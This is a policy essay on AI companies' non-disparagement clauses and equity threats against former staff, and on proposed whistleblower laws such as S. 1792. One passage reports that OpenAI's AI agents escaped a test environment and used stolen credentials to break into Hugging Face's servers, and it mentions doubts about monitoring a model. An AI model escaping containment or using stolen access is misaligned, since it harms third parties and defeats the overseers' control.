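OpenAI also adopted this policy without needing its former employees' consent and could presumably withdraw it in the same way, so it protects them less than a right would. On 22 July 2024, five senators tried to get a firmer commitment. In a letter (U.S. Senate, 2024), they asked whether OpenAI would remove any other provision that it could use to penalise employees who publicly raised concerns, such as by excluding them from tender offers. If not, they asked why, and what safeguards would stop OpenAI from using such provisions against whistleblowers.

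In reply, OpenAI repeated that it had never cancelled vested equity and said it had told staff so in May and July, but it made no commitment about tender offers. The omission is odd, because OpenAI could have cited the policy it had announced a month earlier. It may have thought the policy had settled the matter, and excluding a critic after so much publicity would have been embarrassing. But a clear commitment would have been more useful to a former employee deciding whether to speak. In August, members of Congress asked Altman to address his company's letter to the senators, along with its employee handbook and its hotline for concerns, according to the law firm Orrick (2024).

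### Secrecy and the policy on raising concerns

The reported parts of the May 2024 memo cover disparagement, solicitation and the cancellation of units, but not the lifelong duty to keep the exit agreement's terms secret. Former employees have since discussed the agreements openly, and OpenAI is not known to have objected. Someone who signed would still be safer with written permission to show her agreement to a journalist or a colleague.

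OpenAI has been more open about its internal reporting rules. In October 2024 it became the first leading AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI, which campaigns for all of them to do so. In that version, OpenAI (2024) told staff to feel free to raise concerns "without fear of reprisal". OpenAI later issued a longer version that deals with AI safety concerns separately from misconduct, which is useful because many safety concerns involve no misconduct. The longer version also has sections on retaliation and reporting to outside bodies. The Information reported that an update to the policy followed similar steps by Anthropic.

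A whistleblowing policy can protect people who report a problem, but it does not amend an equity plan. OpenAI opened its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, when departing staff could still lose their vested units if they did not sign the exit agreement. A former employee would need to check whether the policy's ban on retaliation covers people who have left, and whether retaliation includes cancelling equity, buying it back or excluding someone from a sale.

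### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote in an online discussion that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. Anthropic had come to think that their routine use conflicted with its mission, and had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June.

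According to this account, an employee who refused to sign a severance agreement lost the severance but kept her vested equity. The overseas contracts are harder to defend, because an employee who accepts a ban on her first day has little idea what she may later want to say.

McCandlish also wrote that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. If a signatory wanted to raise concerns about safety at Anthropic, the company would not enforce her agreement. This promise was narrower than OpenAI's release. A former employee who criticised the company's treatment of staff could not rely on it, and she might have to argue about whether criticism of something like a military contract concerned safety. The clause also stayed in her contract, because Anthropic had promised only not to enforce it. However, McCandlish made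 no exception for mutual agreements.

Because Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, outsiders can now use its published equity plans to at least partly test the claim that it never linked silence to vested equity. Former employees also no longer need an invitation to sell their shares.

### Google DeepMind's lifelong ban

The dispute over the lifelong ban on criticism in Google DeepMind's British contracts shows why a new hiring contract does not satisfy the first check. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned in October 2026 over the company's military work, told the BBC that she had decided to ignore the ban, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Dozens of employees then joined an internal discussion about the clause, and some compared it to Orwell's *1984*.

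A Google executive told staff that the company did not apply the restriction to former employees. But Google changed only the contracts of new hires, few of whom are likely to leave soon. A researcher who joined in 2022 and resigns next month will leave under the old terms.

Staff want Google to remove the clause from the contracts they have already signed, perhaps because the company's assurances leave it room to enforce the clause later. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that Google says it does not plan to enforce the agreement after people leave. That is weaker than saying the ban does not apply to former staff, because a company can change its plans. If Google has no intention of using the clause against them, it would lose little by deleting it. One employee told the Washington Post that if the clause is unenforceable, its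 purpose is "to basically intimidate people" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). Google may have a more ordinary reason for keeping the clause, such as the work of amending contracts in several countries, but it does not appear to have given one. Its spokesperson said that it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility".

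DeepMind's reported ban is not known to be tied to equity. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, so Google also cannot stop former staff from selling their shares. A former DeepMind researcher's main financial risk is probably the cost of a lawsuit, which is much smaller than the loss OpenAI's staff feared. The ban still made people hesitate, even though the company said it would not use it.

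| Check | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Clause deleted for new leavers | Met, by its own account | Unmet for anyone who signed the old contract |
| Past signatories released in writing | Unmet; it promised not to enforce the clause over safety concerns | Unmet; it said it does not apply the ban to former staff |
| Plan documents amended | Unknown for individual grants; it says there was never a link to vested equity | Unknown, but no link to equity has come to light |
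| Access to sales guaranteed | Met for shares free of resale restrictions | Met for vested shares, which trade publicly |
| Terms may be disclosed | Met for the fact of having signed, unknown for the full terms | Unknown |
| Company cannot restore the power alone | Unmet for past signatories | Unmet for existing contracts |

Both companies are in the same position on the last check because they left old clauses in place. Either could later decide to enforce them without asking anyone to sign a new document.

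### The commitments in the "Right to Warn" letter

The six checks cover contracts and equity. The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 asked for more, in four commitments that VentureBeat summarised. A company that accepted them would:

1. not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits;
2. provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation;
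3. support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first commitment is the most important for anyone worried about equity. Its phrase "hindering any vested economic benefit" is well chosen because it would cover a forced buyback or exclusion from a tender offer as well as cancellation. Unlike this commitment, OpenAI's promises apply to criticism of any kind, but they also make an exception for mutual agreements.

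The fourth commitment drew the strongest objection. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, supported the spirit of the letter but called it a serious error. He argued that disclosing a leading laboratory's confidential information could be dangerous, however good the motive, and that the letter would let safety staff decide for themselves when to do it. He wrote that AI companies had long let their staff talk publicly about catastrophic risk on the understanding that they kept the company's secrets. He feared that if safety researchers claimed a right to reveal what they learned, colleagues would trust them less and product teams would stop inviting them to meetings. Achiam would have accepted a narrower request to protect discussion of risks as long as it revealed nothing confidential.

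The signatories had partly answered this in the letter, agreeing that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists. The letter does not specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. If the board considers a researcher's warning and rejects it, the researcher may feel that the process failed, while the board believes that it worked. An independent body could decide, but the letter gives it only the job of receiving concerns.

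Achiam's objection does not apply to the first commitment, because people can criticise a company without revealing its secrets. A company that finds the fourth commitment reckless could still adopt the first.

OpenAI responded that it already had ways for employees to express concerns, including an anonymous hotline, and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). The hotline falls short of the second commitment. OpenAI says its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations and may share some with a board committee. Staff may also go to regulators, but OpenAI does not mention an independent expert organisation. It also still forbids current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures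 that the law protects, so it has not accepted the fourth commitment.

One signatory, Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic, said he had nothing to warn about at either company. He signed because he thought any company trying to build AGI should guarantee in advance the right to warn.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The conflict between secrecy and warning led to an open dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. In July, the company had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

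OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, and it has not disclosed the specific violations.

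The researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October denying that they had leaked concerns to The Information about whether OpenAI could still monitor its latest model, Astra. They also denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They feared the company would use their dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access, and said colleagues had become afraid to speak.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) includes individual accounts from Korbak and Wang. Korbak, the technical contact for METR, said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to the executive's email for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted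 on her request to remove that access. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Korbak, Wang and OpenAI all describe a dispute over information. The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI had authorised what Korbak and Wang did, and whether it would have treated the same conduct as seriously in people who had caused it less trouble. Access records and OpenAI's instructions to Korbak about METR could largely settle the first point. Settling the second would require comparing their treatment with how the company handled similar breaches by other staff.

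No published account of the dismissals appears to mention any effect on the researchers' equity. They would normally have lost any unvested equity, and that loss can give a company something to bargain with. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said that he lost his job just before his first equity vested, and that the company offered him the equity, worth nearly $1 million, if he signed its exit papers. He refused. OpenAI's promise covers only vested equity, so it would not prevent an offer like this. There is no report that OpenAI made such an offer to Korbak, Balesni or Wang.

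All three criticised OpenAI by name within about a week of their dismissal, which fits the company's statement that it no longer asks departing staff for silence. What happens to their vested equity is a harder test, because the old documents gave OpenAI its widest discretion over people it had dismissed. If OpenAI kept the 60-day deadline for signing a release after the restructuring, it would have passed for them around the end of November 2026, so they should know by now whether the company still uses it.

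## Drafting a law that removes the threat

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each kept some freedom to go back on what they had told former staff. A law could instead remove every AI company's power to punish critics. Its drafters would have to decide whom it protects, what those people may report and to whom, which acts by a company are unlawful, what an injured employee can recover, and who enforces the rules.

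Small changes to a law's wording can remove much of its protection. While California was considering SB 53, LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* called the range of people the bill covered "close to ideal" because it then included contractors and unpaid advisers. Late amendments narrowed eligibility (Winshell 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*), and the final law protects only employees who work on certain safety risks.

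### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act in Congress

The leading federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3460, in the House. Chris Coons, one of the Democratic senators, was concerned that technology companies know much more than regulators and the public about the harms of their products (Office of Senator Coons, 2025).

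Bullock and Arnold wrote in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (June 2025) that the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, because it had support from both parties and little opposition from industry. It has made little progress since. The U.S. Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and the tracking site wtfvote.us lists no later action.

In June 2026, Grassley and Coons tried another route by offering nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The Congressional Record (2026) lists an amendment from the two senators on 24 June as "ordered to lie on the table", meaning the Senate could take it up later but had not yet considered it. Other AI legislation was also moving slowly. According to Saxena (2026), none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer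 had reached the House floor by mid-September. If Congress does not pass the protections before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

A rival proposal would protect fewer reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes protection for employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law, but does not mention dangers that break no law. The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically target AI model development, possibly including SB 53, which protects some warnings about lawful but catastrophic risks. It would partly make up for this by requiring large developers to follow a published safety framework, which would make breaking the framework a violation of federal law.

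### Who may report what, and to whom

S. 1792 protects current and former employees and independent contractors, whereas SB 53 leaves unclear whether former staff are covered. S. 1792 defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work. This excludes many outside researchers who test models before release, because their organisations often work with the developer as unpaid partners. Gitau and colleagues, writing for AIWI and the research group CARMA, propose extending the bill to anyone a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

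The bill covers reports on three subjects:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology;
- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a company's failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security.

William Saunders' account of engineers who could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and taken its most advanced models would closely fit the first of these, even if the weakness broke no law.

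The words "appropriately respond" are more controversial. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company releases the model with safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around. Under the bill, an employee who reports this would need to show both the danger and a problem with the company's response. Gitau and colleagues want to delete the requirement because no comparable federal law has it, and because a company could cite almost any response, however superficial, as a defence.

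They may overstate the burden, since the employee needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. The phrase also has a sensible purpose. Safety teams look for dangers every day, and without the phrase the law would protect reports to the government about problems the company had already fixed. But a researcher often can't see what managers did with her findings, so she may struggle to judge whether their response was adequate. Illinois has no such requirement. According to LawAI, its law protects any employee who believes in good faith that she is reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

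She could take her report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US attorney general, a member or committee of Congress, or someone in the company with authority to deal with the problem. The list leaves out journalists, campaign groups and the public, so Daniel Kokotajlo's remark to a newspaper that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI would have had no protection, and neither would the engineer's post about her former employer's weak safety policy. A non-disparagement clause most directly forbids statements like these.

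### Whether a threat to equity counts as retaliation

The bill forbids an employer to "discharge, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist, harass, or in any other manner discriminate" against someone because of a protected report, and extends this to the terms and conditions of "post-employment". It does not mention equity, and Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether a court would apply this wording to an equity clawback.

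Suppose a former researcher with $2 million in vested units tells a federal agency that managers ignored a test showing that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the company then cancels her units because of the report, she has a good case. Keeping vested equity naturally counts as a post-employment term, and the words "in any other manner" can cover punishments that Congress did not list. The same reasoning applies if the company forces her to sell the units back at half the market price, unless it did the same to everyone who left.

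Exclusion from a tender offer is harder to classify. The company could say that a sale is an occasional opportunity, not a term of post-employment, particularly if its documents promise no right to take part. A former employee who had reported a concern would answer that the company invited other former staff and excluded her because of her report. Her answer is weaker if the company applied a rule to all former staff, such as OpenAI's old $2 million limit, because it would have treated her the same way if she had reported nothing.

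Bare threats are the hardest to cover. The bill lists threats as a form of retaliation, but only if the company makes them because of something the person has already done. OpenAI made its threats when people left, before most of them had reported anything. Kokotajlo risked his units by refusing to sign, which the bill does not protect. A company could therefore send OpenAI's old exit papers to every departing employee without clearly retaliating against any of them.

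A separate provision of the bill bars any agreement from waiving or altering the rights the bill creates. If a researcher signed a ban on criticism and then reported to an agency, the company could not use the ban to defeat her claim. But this protection would not encourage her to report unless she knew about it. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which found that sweeping NDAs discourage employees from reporting even when the NDAs are unenforceable, because employees don't know they are unenforceable.

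The definition of "employer" could also cause a problem. OpenAI's staff worked for OpenAI but held their units in Aestas, a separate company. If Aestas cancelled someone's units, it could argue that it had never employed her. The bill forbids indirect retaliation, which should help, but a similar argument succeeded under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress amended the law in 2010 to close this gap. A drafter can avoid the same problem by defining "employer" to include any affiliate that issues or controls employees' equity.

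### Whether back pay would make good the loss

An employee who wins under the bill receives reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensatory damages including legal costs, and "any other appropriate remedy". The first two were designed for people who lose their jobs. A former researcher who resigned a year before the company cancelled her units has no job to return to and no lost salary, so neither remedy would help her.

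She would have to rely on compensatory damages, which could in principle cover the full $2 million, or on an order restoring her units. If the company is private, an order would be better for her because the court would not have to value the equity. Gitau and colleagues note that courts have treated damages for lost equity as speculative and dependent on the facts of each case.

Damages would be an especially poor remedy for exclusion from a sale. OpenAI's staff could sell at a valuation of $500 billion in 2025 and $852 billion in August 2026. If the company had kept a critic out of the earlier sale and admitted her to the later one, it could argue that the delay had made her richer. She would still have gone without the money for most of a year and carried the risk that the price would fall. A court could protect her better by ordering the company to admit her before the earlier sale closed.

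How much a dismissed employee recovers depends on whether "back pay" includes equity. If it covers only salary, doubling it fully replaces a year's lost pay only if equity was no more than half of the total. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures for Anthropic engineers, who earned a median of about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. At those shares, double salary would replace 86–112% of an engineer's lost pay. At OpenAI, an employee with a $200,000 salary and the 2025 average of $1.5 million in equity would lose $1.7 million and receive $400,000, or about 24% of the loss.

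The size of an award also affects deterrence. Gitau and colleagues believe a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation would hardly notice a $600,000 award.

To obtain any of this, she would first have to complain to the Labor Department. She would have to show that her report contributed to the company's decision, which is easier than proving that it was the main reason. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to a federal court and a jury. The bill sets time limits of up to six years for the court case, but its rules for the initial complaint come from an aviation law that normally allows only 90 days. A former employee who learns months later that the company left her out of a share sale might therefore be too late to complain. The drafter should set a longer deadline for the initial complaint.

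### AIWI's proposed amendments

In July 2026 Gitau and colleagues published amendments that would strengthen the bill. The amendments would define back pay to include "equity or equity-like compensation". This would help a dismissed employee recover unvested units, and it might cover a former employee's cancelled units too, since the company would still owe them to her. But it would not help someone whom the company kept out of a sale, because she would still own all the equity she was owed.

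Sayidali and colleagues prefer a single sentence that expressly makes equity clawbacks a form of retaliation. This would settle whether the law forbids cancellation, whereas a wider definition of back pay would only increase what the employee recovers afterwards. The sentence would have to define "clawback", because a narrow reading covers cancellation but not exclusion from a sale, even though they describe control over tender offers in the same article as a source of "enormous leverage".

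The most important proposed amendment for departing staff would forbid companies to impede or discourage a protected report, including by "imposing, maintaining, enforcing, or threatening to enforce" an agreement that people could reasonably take to restrict reporting. It follows the SEC's Rule 21F-17 and would apply even if nobody had yet tried to report. OpenAI's old exit agreement might well have broken it, because a departing employee could have read the lifelong ban on criticising the company as covering a warning to a regulator. The bill lets people bring a complaint only over retaliation, so the drafter would also have to extend its enforcement provisions to the new prohibition. Even then, a company could comply by adding a sentence that permits reports to the authorities, while continuing to threaten anyone who criticised it in public.

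Another amendment would protect some public disclosures. An employee could go public if she had already reported the problem and nobody had acted within a reasonable time, or if she reasonably believed that there was an imminent and serious danger or that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. The amendment would not protect disclosures of classified information. European and British law already have similar rules, but Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that letting employees go directly to the public would be unprecedented in the United States. The amendment would help the researcher who found the dangerous test result, but it would not clearly help someone who merely thinks a published policy is weak, because she has no specific danger to disclose.

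Under one procedural amendment, if a company punished someone within 90 days of a report, the law would presume that the report was the reason unless the company showed otherwise. This presumption suits dismissals better than exclusion from share sales, which may happen only once a year, so the next sale would often fall outside the 90 days. A second amendment would let a court issue an order while a case continues, on a showing of reasonable cause. Such an order could let a former employee take part in a sale that would close long before her case ended.

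The amendments would also add fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation. A company with $5 billion in revenue could be fined up to $50 million per violation, five times what D. E. Shaw paid. Individuals who knowingly took part in retaliation could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the employee had reported a substantial and specific danger. Since that kind of danger is a main subject of the bill, the longer sentence could apply in many cases. The threat would make managers more careful, but it might also lead an industry that has barely opposed the bill to fight it.

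### Remedies aimed at equity itself

Whistleblower laws protect people based on what they report and to whom. A legislature could instead regulate the equity itself, so that former employees would be protected whether they wrote to a regulator or posted on social media. There are four main ways to do this.

**A law could treat vested equity as wages.** In California, existing rules against withholding earned pay or demanding a release in return for it would then apply. The law would also settle an argument that employees may be losing, since Gitau and colleagues cite *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, in which a court held that stock options are not wages. It would protect employees well against cancellation but much less against exclusion from tender offers, because a company that has delivered the units has paid the wage, whether or not the employee can sell them. Wages are normally due in cash soon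 after someone leaves, so the drafter would have to change that rule for equity, as a private company can't be expected to buy out every departing employee within 72 hours. The law would also need exceptions for the clawbacks that securities law requires after a company has published false accounts.

**A law could void any condition that ties equity to silence.** This approach is narrower and fits the problem better. A company could still set vesting dates and recover pay after fraud, but it could not cancel units, repurchase them or bar their holder from a sale because she had criticised the company or refused to promise silence. A critic may never be able to prove that her criticism was the cause, though, because a company that decides at its "sole and absolute discretion" who may sell does not have to give a reason. The law could therefore require the company to prove that it had an independent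 reason.

LawAI describes declaring a clause unenforceable as less controversial than banning it. The difference matters for equity because a company could leave an unenforceable condition in its agreements and still benefit from it, as the evidence on noncompetes suggests. A ban with a penalty for each agreement that contains the clause would give the company a reason to remove it.

**The law could require new payment for a non-disparagement clause**, such as severance, which the employee could refuse without losing anything she had earned. Anthropic's severance agreements, as its co-founder described them, already worked this way. A company could offer $100 and claim to have complied, so the law might set a minimum, perhaps a number of weeks' pay. High payments would raise a different problem, since the rule would allow an offer like the one Leopold Aschenbrenner described, of unvested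 equity in return for signing. The rule would protect what employees had already earned, but it would not help the public if they accepted such an offer.

**The law could require companies to disclose their exit terms.** Recruits could then read the exit agreement before joining and compare companies. Competition for staff, which has already shortened vesting cliffs, might also lead companies to drop unpopular exit terms. On its own, though, disclosure could make the threat stronger, because staff could no longer argue that they had no notice of the ban. The law should therefore also make the worst terms unlawful. It should let former employees show their agreements to anyone, so that outsiders can check what companies disclose.

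### Rewards and a whistleblower office

A reward could leave an employee better off than she was before she spoke, which protection alone cannot do. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information, and had paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people by June 2025, according to Bullock and Arnold. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that S. 1792 has no such awards because Congress usually creates them only when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI.

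Beri and Baker propose a dedicated AI whistleblower office that would pay similar or larger shares. They base their advice partly on their study of 30 notable whistleblowers. For each case they filled in 58 fields, such as the whistleblower's motives and the order in which the person told others, typically after 90 to 180 minutes of research in interviews, news reports and academic work. The sample leaves out people whose reports had no effect and people who stayed silent.

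The study is weak evidence for rewards in particular, because only four of the 30 people used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker have better evidence, including the record of the SEC's programme and a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report. They concede that the experiments conflict on whether payment weakens people's moral motives.

Half of the 30 people first reported inside their own organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it, so a law needs to protect both kinds of report. Many had doubted that anyone would act on a report, which makes the office's staffing important. The SEC, whose team critics consider far too small, received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. The proposed office would accept anonymous tips and advise people who were unsure whether they had found a violation.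 That advice might help a former employee with threatening exit papers more than a reward would, since someone independent could tell her which clauses were void.

Rewards would have to be large to outweigh a serious threat to equity. In the earlier worked example, the researcher with $2 million in vested units expected speaking out to cost her $1.02 million. If she thought her report had a 10% chance of leading to a penalty, and the office paid 30% of it, the penalty would have to be $34 million for the expected reward to match her expected cost:

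0.1 × 0.3 × $34 million = $1.02 million

The draft Great American AI Act would impose fines of up to $1 million a day, so a violation would have to continue for 34 days at the maximum rate for the fines to reach that sum. Removing the threat to her equity would cut her expected cost by $920,000, whether or not a penalty was imposed. It would also help people whose concerns involve no violation of the law, and therefore no penalty to share.

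### How the remedies compare

The table shows how each remedy, if enacted alone, would apply to four things a company might do to a former employee because of what she said or refused to sign.

| Remedy | Speech it covers | Cancellation | Exclusion from a sale | Low-price repurchase | Bare threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1792 as introduced | Reports to officials or inside the company | Probably unlawful | Arguable | Probably unlawful | Unlawful only after a report |
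| S. 1792 with AIWI's amendments | The same, and some public warnings | Probably unlawful, with better compensation | Arguable, but a court could act before the sale closes | Probably unlawful | Unlawful if it could discourage a protected report |
| A sentence naming equity clawbacks as retaliation | The same as S. 1792 | Unlawful | Unlawful only if the sentence mentions sales | Unlawful if the sentence mentions repurchases | Unlawful only after a report |
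| Vested equity as wages | Any | Unlawful | Allowed | She could claim the shortfall | Weaker, because she could recover the units |
| Voiding conditions tied to silence | Any | Unlawful | Unlawful, but hard to prove | Unlawful, but hard to prove | Void, though it may still frighten people |
| New payment for a non-disparagement clause | Any, unless she accepts payment | Allowed unless another law forbids it | Allowed | Allowed | She can refuse the clause, but other threats remain |
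| Disclosure of exit terms | None | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | She learns of it earlier |
| Financial rewards | Reports that lead to a penalty | May offset the loss | May offset the loss | May offset the loss | May outweigh it |
| Whistleblower office | Reports to the office | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only | Advice may reduce the fear |

Only the rule against conditions tied to silence covers all four acts and ordinary public criticism. It still needs to be paired with measures that address proof and the fear that a void clause can cause. S. 1792 would protect current employees from dismissal and give people a legal way to warn the government, which the equity rules cannot do.

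### Objections and replies

*The laws would encourage leaks.* LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring its staff. Publishing how a model can do harm could also help someone use it that way. S. 1792 avoids most of this by limiting outside reports to officials. It also protects only "lawful" acts. That may be too cautious, because federal immunity for revealing trade secrets covers reports of suspected violations of law, but not of dangers that are legal. The objection applies more strongly to AIWI's protection for public disclosures, because an employee would decide for herself that a danger was imminent. LawAI suggests designating an office that handles secrets securely, which would give her a safer alternative. The equity rules hardly raise the issue, because they would leave every NDA in force and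 only stop a company from using vested equity to punish criticism.

*People would make claims in bad faith.* An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work might file a safety report so that her dismissal looks like retaliation. Luskin notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the bill requires good faith, not proof that anyone broke the law. The bill's text requires a reasonable belief, which excludes a report that no sensible colleague would take seriously, but not a reasonable report made for selfish motives. A presumption of retaliation would make such reports more tempting. But in a dispute like the one over the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, a presumption would make the company produce its evidence, which it could do if the misconduct was real. Beri and Baker argue that the harm from false tips to a reward office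 depends on how often they succeed, because a company that expects fines whether or not it obeys the law has little reason to obey it.

The argument that adults should be free to sell their silence is fairly strong against a complete ban on non-disparagement clauses, but much weaker against a rule that requires new payment for them. Some people would gladly take $75,000 in return for not criticising a company they have no wish to discuss. A complete ban would take that choice away, and might lead companies to offer less severance, much as Delaware's Supreme Court feared for other benefits in its forfeiture cases. A rule that requires new payment leaves both sides free to make a deal, whereas an employee who must sign or lose what she has already earned is paid nothing new for her silence.

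One objection is that start-ups could not afford to comply. Bullock and Arnold reply that S. 1792 asks companies only to refrain from retaliation and imposes no new duties on them. That is a good answer for the bill, which applies to employers of any size, but a less complete one for the equity rules, because a small company would have to pay a lawyer to revise its plan and might lose a simple way to buy out former employees. It could still buy everyone out on the same neutral terms. A legislature could also exempt small companies. The value of employees' equity would be a better test of size than revenue, because an AI laboratory can be worth billions of dollars before it sells much.

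### A short provision and a test

These invented paragraphs combine the rule against conditions tied to silence with new payment, a burden of proof on the company and exceptions that meet some of the objections:

> (a) A company, or an affiliate that issues or controls its equity, may not cancel, reduce or repurchase a person's vested equity, exclude her from a sale or refuse consent to a transfer because she criticised the company, reported a concern about it or declined to promise silence.
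>
> (b) Any term that permits such an act is void. No company may include such a term in an agreement or threaten to rely on it.
>
> (c) A departing employee's promise not to criticise the company is void unless she received something of value for it that she was not already entitled to.
>
> (d) If a company takes a step listed in (a) within two years of the person's statement or refusal, it must prove that it would have taken that step anyway.
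>
> (e) This section does not affect vesting, claims over trade secrets or defamation, or the recovery of pay because of fraud or incorrect accounts.

The drafter would still have to decide who can enforce the law. Former employees should be able to sue for the return of their units, but a confidential settlement would leave other employees' agreements unchanged. A labour department or state attorney general could take action over the company's standard agreement and fine the company for each copy, even before anyone loses equity.

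This provision would make Clause 11.4 of the engineer's operating agreement largely unenforceable. Her former employer could not treat her post about its safety policy as "Detrimental Conduct", or use the post as grounds to buy her $1.5 million of units for $750,000 or exclude her from tender offers. If she had promised silence in return for severance and then published the post, the company could sue her for breaking that promise, but her vested units would be safe.

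The company could still apply a rule that hurts all former employees equally, such as a low limit on how much they may sell. A former employee would then wait years for her money, and might stay quiet for fear of what the company would do next. To prevent this, a legislature would have to give former staff the same access to share sales as current staff. That would interfere much more with how private companies manage their shares, and it would need an exception for people who now work for competitors.
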